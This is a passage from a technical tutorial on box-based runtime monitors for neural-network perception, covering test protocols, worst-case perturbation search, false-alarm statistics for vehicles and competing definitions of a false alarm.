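1. Store the codes of all training inputs in a binary decision diagram.
2. Build the set of all corners, in which every neuron has the code 000 or 111.
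3. Remove the corners that occur in the training set.
4. Add all codes within a chosen Hamming distance to the training set, and remove the corners that this larger set contains.

In the running example, with the plain box and $\delta = 0.1$ for both neurons, the codes are 011 111 for A, 111 000 for B and 000 011 for C. Only B lies in a corner. The unsupported corners 000 111 and 111 111 each differ from a training code by one bit, but 000 000 differs from the nearest one by two. With a distance of 1 in the last step, the method keeps only 000 000, the corner where both neurons are near their minimum. However, the outermost points of all three unsupported corners are 0.2 from the nearest training vector. The bit distances differ because of where the interval limits fall, and using more bits per neuron would make the ranking of corners more accurate.

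A corner of one box can lie inside another box that has training data there. The method therefore discards any proposed corner whose outermost point lies well inside another box.

To test what the network does in such corners, Cheng and colleagues monitored 40 neurons of an MNIST network, chose 1,000 unsupported corners and drew ten random feature vectors from each. They fed these vectors directly into the later layers. The network was highly confident about vectors from many corners, including some more than three bits away from any training code.

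They then retrained the layers after the monitored one on the feature vectors of the original images, with their usual labels, and on the corner vectors, with a target probability of 1/10 for each of the ten digits. After retraining, the average confidence on the corner vectors was 1/10. Accuracy fell from 99.34% to 99.24% on the training images and rose from 98.8% to 98.84% on the test images. The monitor still accepts these corners, so the system also needs a confidence check to catch inputs that fall in them.

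This result seems to concern only the corners that the network was retrained on, which are a minute fraction of the total. It is also unclear how many corners real images can reach. Cheng and colleagues gradually changed training images to push their feature vectors into chosen corners. In one case, the network classified a "1" moved into a corner as a "4". But when the corners were small, the search often had difficulty reaching a particular one, and only a formal proof could establish that no image reaches it.

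Retraining the later layers leaves the box valid, since the monitored values don't change. Retraining does invalidate an assume-guarantee proof, because the proof is about the layers that changed. If the monitor keeps a separate record for each class, the builder also has to check whether retraining changed the predicted class of any training input, because the monitor would then compare that input with a different record.

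If an allowed perturbation can move a training input into an unsupported corner, retraining also lowers the network's confidence on that perturbed input, and the confidence check may give a false alarm. The builder can avoid this by treating every corner that overlaps a training input's perturbation bounds as supported.

### Box monitors for object detection

The largest test of clustered boxes is on object detectors, which find and classify several objects in one image. *BAM* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2024) adds boxes to Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes up to 1,000 image regions and then classifies each one. The monitor reads the values of 1,024 neurons for each detected object and compares them with the boxes of the predicted class.

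The builder sets the average number of training objects per cluster, which ranged from 100 to 300 in the tests. With so many neurons and such small clusters, tight boxes would reject most new objects. Wu and colleagues therefore enlarge the boxes until they accept 95% of familiar objects. Cluster size then made little difference to detection, perhaps because the enlargement compensates for tighter boxes.

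Experiments compared the monitor with VOS, a method that retrains the detector with artificial outliers. They used two driving datasets, three versions of the detector and three sources of unfamiliar objects, for 18 combinations in all. The monitor missed fewer unfamiliar objects than VOS in 16 of them. For one detector trained on KITTI, a set of road scenes, the share of unfamiliar objects that the monitor accepted fell from 16.0% to 3.7% on one source and from 19.0% to 5.2% on another. On BDD100K, a more varied driving dataset, the share fell from 48.9% to 37.8% and from 53.6% to 47.6%, so the monitor still missed many unfamiliar objects.

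These rates also depend on a high false-alarm rate. If the monitor wrongly rejects 5% of familiar objects, and the alarms are independent, an image with ten familiar objects has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Wu and colleagues did not test noisy or brightened images, so it is unknown how much worse the monitor would perform if it also had to tolerate those.

Checking the boxes added little processing time on KITTI, raising it from 40.8 to 41.1 milliseconds. On BDD100K, where the "car" class alone had 7,000 boxes, the time per image rose by about 10%, from 85.4 to 94.4 milliseconds. That leaves less than 6 milliseconds to spare per image with a camera that delivers ten images per second.

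## Measuring false alarms and missed detections under perturbation

Most tests of monitors, including those of BAM, use clean images. If a monitor has to tolerate noise, the builder must measure false alarms and missed detections on noisy versions of images that were not used to build or tune it. Perturbed copies of the training images are unsuitable because a robust monitor, by construction, never warns on them when the perturbation is within the chosen $\Delta$, whereas the plain box in the running example warned on 58% of them. Testing on these copies would favour the robust monitor even if it did badly on new scenes.

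### A test protocol

The builder needs separate sets of images to build the monitor's record, tune the monitor and run the final test. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared about 40 detectors of unfamiliar images in *OpenOOD v1.5* and point out that several earlier studies had tuned their detectors on the test images. In their own benchmark, no class of unfamiliar object appears in both the tuning and test sets.

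The final test then needs these measurements:

| Test inputs | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Clean held-out images | Share with a warning |
| The same images with the extra noise expected in operation | Share with a warning |
| The same images with realistic changes, and new recordings of the same places | Share with a warning, for each type and strength of change |
| The same images under the worst allowed perturbation | Lower and upper limits on the share with a warning |
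| Unfamiliar objects of several kinds, clean | Share without a warning |
| The same unfamiliar objects with noise and realistic changes | Share without a warning |
| Clean held-out images, compared with the training images | Share within $\Delta$ of a training image |

ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 types of corruption at five strengths each, is a common choice for testing realistic changes. Zhang and colleagues draw 10,000 images from these 75 combinations, or about 133 per combination. The full sample is large enough to estimate an average, but 133 images are too few to measure a false-alarm rate near 1% for any one type and strength. Artificial changes also cannot replace new recordings, because builders only simulate the changes they think of.

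The test should include several kinds of unfamiliar objects because a monitor can detect one kind well and another poorly. In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues use their own experiment as an example of poor practice because its only unfamiliar inputs were pictures of clothing.

The last measurement indicates how much of the result the robust guarantee can explain. It helps to count false alarms in two groups, held-out images within $\Delta$ of a training image and all other held-out images. A robust monitor with a single record cannot warn on the first group, so a warning there points to an error in the bounds or the software. Only the larger region can reduce false alarms in the second group. For camera images, the first group will usually be tiny. Guérin and colleagues cite a finding that, in spaces with as many dimensions as images, even ordinary test images almost never lie between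 training images. They conclude that only the training images are unambiguously familiar.

The test should also run on the hardware that will run the monitor. *Monitizer* reports that a Mahalanobis detector tested on digits with inverted colours had an AUROC of 100% on a GPU and 12% on a CPU. The two processors' numbers differed by at most about a millionth, but a routine that computes the covariance matrix magnified the difference. A box monitor doesn't use that routine, but a plain box has training points exactly on its faces, so a difference of a millionth can make it warn on its own training data. A tiny fixed margin around the box prevents this.

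### Searching for the worst case

Random noise rarely finds the worst perturbation, because most of the individual changes cancel out. A search has to aim for an alarm. For a box monitor, it works like this:

1. Pick one limit of the box, such as the maximum of neuron $j$.
2. Compute the gradient of that neuron with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that pushes the neuron towards the limit, without exceeding a total change of $\Delta$.
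4. Repeat until the monitor warns or the steps run out, then try the next limit.

A monitor on 84 neurons has 168 limits to try, two per neuron, and starting with the closest ones saves time. If no neuron switches on or off within $\Delta$, the network is affine in that range, so one full step gives the exact worst case.

Running the monitor on the altered image confirms any alarm found this way, so the share of held-out images with a found alarm is a lower bound on the worst-case false-alarm rate for that test set. The true rate may be higher because the search can miss perturbations that cause alarms. Perturbation bounds give an upper bound on the rate. If an image's bounds lie wholly inside the accepted region, no allowed perturbation can cause an alarm, so the rate is at most the share of images that fail this check.

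Suppose the search finds alarms for 120 of 1,000 held-out images, and the bounds rule out alarms for another 700. The remaining 180 images are undecided, so the worst-case rate on this set is between 12% and 30%. The builder can run a longer search or a tighter bounding method on just those 180.

Loose bounds can leave an input undecided even when exact bounds would settle it. In the running example, with $\Delta = 0.05$, the exact bounds for the held-out input (0.85, 0.45) just fit inside the plain box, so no search can find an alarm, but the looser interval bounds can't rule one out.

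For clustered boxes, it is enough for one box to contain all the bounds. This is stricter than necessary, because two overlapping boxes might cover the bounds together. For an on-off monitor, the record has to contain every pattern the bounds allow.

The same methods can measure missed detections on unfamiliar inputs. The search now looks for a perturbation that brings the feature vector into the region, and each one found proves a missed detection. If the bounds on even one neuron lie wholly outside that neuron's range in the region, the monitor will warn under every allowed perturbation. The strange input at (2.0, 0.4) has bounds of [3.9, 4.1] for $z_2$, well above the robust box's maximum of 2.1, so the monitor is guaranteed to detect it.

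### Deliberate attacks

An attacker can use such a search to make a monitor reject familiar inputs, which could stop a vehicle needlessly, or accept unfamiliar ones. Fort's *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* describes both kinds of attack. Zhang and colleagues cite 2023 work that found that adding a detector gives attackers another target, and that existing detectors are easy to defeat. *HALO* (2025) proposes a joint optimisation method to make detectors more robust.

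Perturbation bounds help against attacks that cause false alarms, within their stated limits, but they make it easier for an attacker to get an input accepted that should raise an alarm. For example, the input (1.1, 0.4) has the feature vector (0.8, 2.2), which lies outside the plain box. An attacker has to lower $x_1$ by 0.1 to get it accepted by the plain box, but a change of 0.05 is enough for the exact robust box. The looser box from interval propagation accepts the input unchanged. A builder who expects attacks therefore has to report the worst-case detection rate along with the worst-case false-alarm rate, since reducing false alarms may have also reduced detection.

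Zhang and colleagues also warn that detectors that use stored features of training images can leak private data. A monitor with a box for every training image stores far more information about those images than a single box, which keeps only each neuron's lowest and highest values.

### Comparing monitors at the same false-alarm rate

The race-track test did not compare the robust box with plain boxes enlarged in other ways. That comparison would show whether perturbation bounds put the extra space in the right places. A builder can enlarge a plain box by scaling it by one factor, by including noisy copies of the training images in the data used to build it, or by adding a margin based on each neuron's standard deviation.

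The builder adjusts the boxes to have the same false-alarm rate on the tuning images, including images with noise and realistic changes. In the final test, the builder compares how many unfamiliar objects each box catches and checks that the false-alarm rates still match on fresh images.

The running example shows why this comparison is necessary. Its robust box, [0.5, 1.1] by [1.5, 2.1], is the plain box scaled by an enlargement factor of 0.5. At equal false-alarm rates the two monitors are therefore identical, and the bounds only provide a reason for choosing 0.5. Perturbation bounds can improve detection only if they widen ranges most for the neurons that real disturbances move most.

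Matching the monitors' false-alarm rates takes a lot of data. A count of 10 false alarms has a standard error of about 3, so two monitors with 10 false alarms each could easily have true rates that differ by a third. To compare detection, it is best to test both monitors on the same unfamiliar images and look only at those where they disagree. If the robust box catches 40 images that the scaled box misses, and the scaled box catches 25 that the robust box misses, the difference of 15 has a standard error of about $\sqrt{40 + 25} \approx 8$, so chance could still explain it.

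Many papers instead compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. A box monitor only accepts or rejects an input, so it has one detection rate and one false-alarm rate, which give a single point rather than a curve. *Monitizer* leaves the box monitor out of its AUROC comparison for this reason. Varying a threshold on the score $s(x)$, the smallest enlargement factor at which the box accepts an input, gives a curve from which AUROC can be computed.

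AUROC is a poor guide for a monitor that must rarely give false alarms. The part of the curve with false-alarm rates below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to the AUROC, so one monitor can have a higher AUROC than another but a lower detection rate at the false-alarm rates acceptable in a car.

### Alarms per hour

If a monitor checks $r$ frames per second and warns on a share $p$ of ordinary frames, the average time between false alarms is

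$$\frac{1}{p \cdot r} \text{ seconds.}$$

At 10 frames per second, a 1% false alarm rate, which Cheng considers too high, means one false alarm every 10 seconds. His plain race-track monitor, at 0.62%, would give one every 16 seconds, and the robust monitors, at 0.125%, would give one every 80 seconds, or 45 an hour. If the vehicle also met one unfamiliar object per hour and a robust monitor raised a single alarm for it, only one of that hour's 46 alarms would be real.

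These are averages, and false alarms often come in groups. At a rate of 0.1%, the 36 warnings in an hour could be separate interruptions or a single 3.6-second episode caused by low sun, which is much easier to tolerate. A test report should therefore give the number of separate episodes as well as the share of frames.

Low rates are hard to confirm. *Monitizer* can calculate a 95% confidence interval for a measured rate $\hat p$ from $n$ inputs with the formula

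$$\hat p \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{\hat p (1 - \hat p)}{n}}.$$

This works well when there are plenty of alarms. With no alarms at all, the interval runs from zero to zero, as if the test had proved that false alarms never happen. The correct bound comes from asking how high the true rate $p$ could be if $n$ independent frames gave no alarm. The probability of that result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting it to 5% gives

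$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, the true rate is no higher than this.

| False-alarm rate to confirm | Average time between alarms | Independent frames needed, with no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 seconds | 300 |
| 0.62% | 16 seconds | 480 |
| 0.125% | 80 seconds | 2,400 |
| 1 in 36,000 | 1 hour | 108,000 |

A monitor's true rate must be well below the target for it to pass such a test reliably. A monitor with a true rate of 0.0625%, half the target in the third row, has only a 22% chance of raising no alarms in 2,400 frames. A test that allows one alarm needs about 3,800 frames.

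At 10 frames per second, 2,400 frames cover only four minutes of driving and are not independent samples. A monitor that raises no alarm on one frame will probably raise none on the next, so its results on these frames may not show how it would behave in other conditions, such as at dusk.

Counting episodes partly avoids this problem. If episodes start independently and at a constant rate, $T$ hours without one bound the rate at $3/T$ per hour with 95% confidence, so three hours without an episode would bound it below one per hour. But the rate is hardly constant between noon and dusk, and the hours have to cover the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. Counting whole drives is more cautious. If 59 independent drives have no false alarms, then at most 5% of such drives have one, with 95% confidence.

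### Requiring several alarms in a row

A simple way to reduce false alarms is to react only when the monitor warns on several consecutive frames. This leaves the monitor's guarantees intact, since it only removes warnings. If each ordinary frame triggers a false alarm with probability 1%, independently of the others, three consecutive false alarms occur about once in a million frames. At 10 frames per second, the average time between false alarms rises from 10 seconds to about 28 hours.

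In practice, false alarms on consecutive frames are not independent. Suppose a false warning on one frame is followed by another on the next frame with probability 90%, as might happen when a change in lighting causes it. Then $0.9^2$, or 81%, of runs of false warnings last at least three frames, so a rule that requires three consecutive warnings removes only 19% of them.

Requiring three warnings in a row works well against isolated false alarms but poorly for scenes at the edge of the region, which need a wider box. For example, a car waiting at a traffic light may face a scene whose feature vector lies on a face of the box. Sensor noise is new in every frame and pushes about half of the frames outside, so three warnings in a row take only 14 frames on average, or 1.4 seconds.

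The rule also delays correct alarms. In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues stress that a vehicle keeps moving between a perception error and its detection, so that even full braking may come too late. The delay from waiting for $k$ warnings in a row depends on how reliably the monitor detects the object in each frame. If it does so with probability $q$, independently in each frame, the average number of frames until the alarm is

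$$\frac{1 - q^k}{(1-q)\,q^k}.$$

A monitor that detects the object in every frame needs three frames instead of one to raise an alarm. This adds 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 3 metres. With $q = 0.5$, the average number of frames needed rises from 2 to 14, which adds 1.2 seconds, or about 17 metres. An object that is visible for only two frames never triggers an alarm.

Raising an alarm after three warnings among the last five frames is a compromise. With $q = 0.5$, this rule raises an alarm within the first half second in 50% of cases, compared with 25% for three in a row. With independent false alarms at 1%, it gives a false alarm about every five hours instead of every 28. The final test has to run the chosen rule on video, because these figures can't be calculated reliably from single-frame rates.

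### What counts as a false alarm

Researchers disagree about whether a warning on an altered image of a familiar object is a false alarm. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) distinguishes three positions: all such images are unfamiliar, all are familiar, or only those that the network classifies correctly are familiar.

The choice can greatly change a result. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 brightened photographs of known objects. The network classifies 800 of them correctly and misclassifies 200. The monitor warns on 150 of the correctly classified photographs and 150 of the misclassified ones.

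| Position | False alarms | Detections |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images are unfamiliar | None | 300 of 1,000 |
| Altered images of known classes are familiar | 300 of 1,000 | None to make |
| Only the network's errors need a warning | 150 of 800 | 150 of 200 |

*Monitizer* takes the first position. It creates test inputs by adding noise to familiar images or changing their contrast, brightness or rotation, and counts a warning on them as correct. The argument for this is that a disturbance can mean a sensor has become unreliable. In the paper's invented example, an engineer's drone has a radar that returns noisy data in bad weather, and she wants a monitor that detects the noise rather than tolerating it. *Monitizer* also requires the distortion to be strong enough to make a familiar input unfamiliar, but gives no general threshold.

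Its results show that a detection rate on altered images can be misleading without the rate on unaltered ones. The developers tuned four monitors for a digit classifier to detect CIFAR-10 photographs while accepting at least 70% of ordinary digits. Energy and ODIN are scores computed from the network's outputs, and the Gaussian monitor is the one by Hashemi and colleagues. The table gives the share of images on which each monitor warned.

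| Monitor | Ordinary digits | Digits with Gaussian noise | Digits with changed lighting | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 9% | 9% | 8% | 0% |
| Gaussian | 29% | 29% | 38% | 99% |
| Energy | 3% | 8% | 2% | 17% |
| ODIN | 17% | 19% | 17% | 2% |

Treating noisy digits as unfamiliar makes the Gaussian monitor seem three times as good as the box monitor at detecting them, but it wasn't reacting to the noise, since it also warned on 29% of ordinary digits. The noise was probably too weak to meet *Monitizer*'s own condition. If noisy digits are instead treated as familiar, the box monitor tolerated the noise almost perfectly, since its warnings rose only from 9.05% to 9.31%. But it also missed every photograph, so it is a poor monitor.

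Zhang and colleagues defend the second position, which they call full-spectrum detection. The test images they count as familiar include ImageNet-C, drawings and other artistic versions of known objects, and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. They argue that a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a blurry dog something new. They add that systems often discard a prediction when the detector raises a warning, so a detector that rejects blurry dogs wastes the network's ability to recognise them.

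Most detectors did badly by this standard. When the altered images counted as familiar, the AUROC of softmax confidence on ImageNet fell from 76.0% to 60.8% against unfamiliar objects similar to the familiar ones. The smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%, was for a method that groups the classes into a two-level hierarchy. Training the network on mixtures of altered images raised the AUROC of a detector called SHE from 61.2% to 69.7%. *ImageNet-OOD* likewise reports that every detector it tested reacted to corrupted images. These results don't cover box monitors, but they suggest that sensitivity to harmless changes is a general weakness of the detectors tested.

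The weakness of full-spectrum evaluation is that the network often misclassifies the altered images. Its accuracy was 54.4% on the full-spectrum test images, down from 76.2% on the ordinary ones. The network was therefore wrong on nearly half of the images for which the evaluation counts an alarm as false.

Guérin and colleagues take the third position. They argue that a monitor exists to stop wrong predictions from causing harm, and that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. When they brightened CIFAR-10 images in steps, the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. No step clearly marks where the images become unfamiliar, but each prediction is either right or wrong.

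The choice also affects which monitor looks best. In the paper's tests of six monitors, the box monitor caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out in the same way at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The comparison is not quite even because the other five monitors had thresholds chosen to balance missed errors against unnecessary warnings, while the box monitor had no threshold to adjust.

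Judging a monitor by the network's errors also has drawbacks. A network that outputs waypoints is never exactly right, so someone has to decide how large an error deserves a warning. On the brightest images, the network was right 38% of the time, and a warning on any image it got right counts as a false alarm, even though few engineers would want a car to keep relying on a network that is wrong on the other 62%. Guérin and colleagues mention a way to avoid this problem, which is to call a whole set of images unfamiliar when the network's accuracy on it falls below a limit the user chooses.

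The positions disagree little about slight perturbations. If the network still classifies 99% of the disturbed images correctly, the second and third positions differ on only 1% of them, and *Monitizer*'s condition excludes distortions that weak. The positions differ more when the disturbance is strong enough to cause more errors. A sensible rule is to set an accuracy limit, count a warning as a false alarm at every disturbance strength where the network stays above that limit, and expect warnings once accuracy falls below the limit.

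Other people may still prefer a different definition, so the builder can publish four counts for each type and strength of perturbation: correct predictions with and without a warning, and wrong predictions with and without one. Anyone can then calculate the rates under all three definitions.

### Familiar objects among the unfamiliar ones

Test sets often label images as unfamiliar even though they show a class the network knows. For example, a set of traffic signs used to test a network trained on CIFAR-10 may include a sign with a picture of a truck, which is one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. *Monitizer* gives this as a case where the monitor is right not to raise an alarm. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from one of their unfamiliar sets for CIFAR-10 and 1,305 from another because they overlapped with the known classes.

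The problem is worse in object detection, where one street scene contains many objects and a test set may label the whole image as unfamiliar. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied why detectors and their filters score poorly on existing benchmarks, and began by correcting the evaluations. Several of them had also developed BAM. Some of the unfamiliar objects that BAM seemed to miss on BDD100K may have been familiar, though its published results do not show how many.

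A simple calculation gives the size of the effect. If a share $c$ of the "unfamiliar" test objects is really familiar, a monitor with a true detection rate $D$ and a false-alarm rate $F$ appears to detect

$$(1 - c)\,D + c\,F.$$

With $c$ = 10%, $D$ = 90% and $F$ = 1%, the measured detection rate is 81.1%. A perfect monitor would have a measured rate of only 90%, lower than the 100% for a monitor that warned on every input.

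The opposite error, labeling unfamiliar frames as familiar, does more damage when false alarms are rare. If 0.5% of the "familiar" frames contain an unfamiliar object and the monitor catches 90% of these, its measured false-alarm rate is at least 0.45%, even if it never gives a real false alarm. That is more than three times the 0.125% rate of the robust race-track monitors.

At such low rates, a person can check every warning by hand. A test with 10,000 familiar frames and a false-alarm rate of 0.5% produces 50 warnings, which take less than an hour to review. The builder should also have a random sample of the unfamiliar objects that drew no warning reviewed, ideally by someone who doesn't know which monitor missed them. A reviewer who knows might excuse the misses of their own monitor but count those of its rivals.
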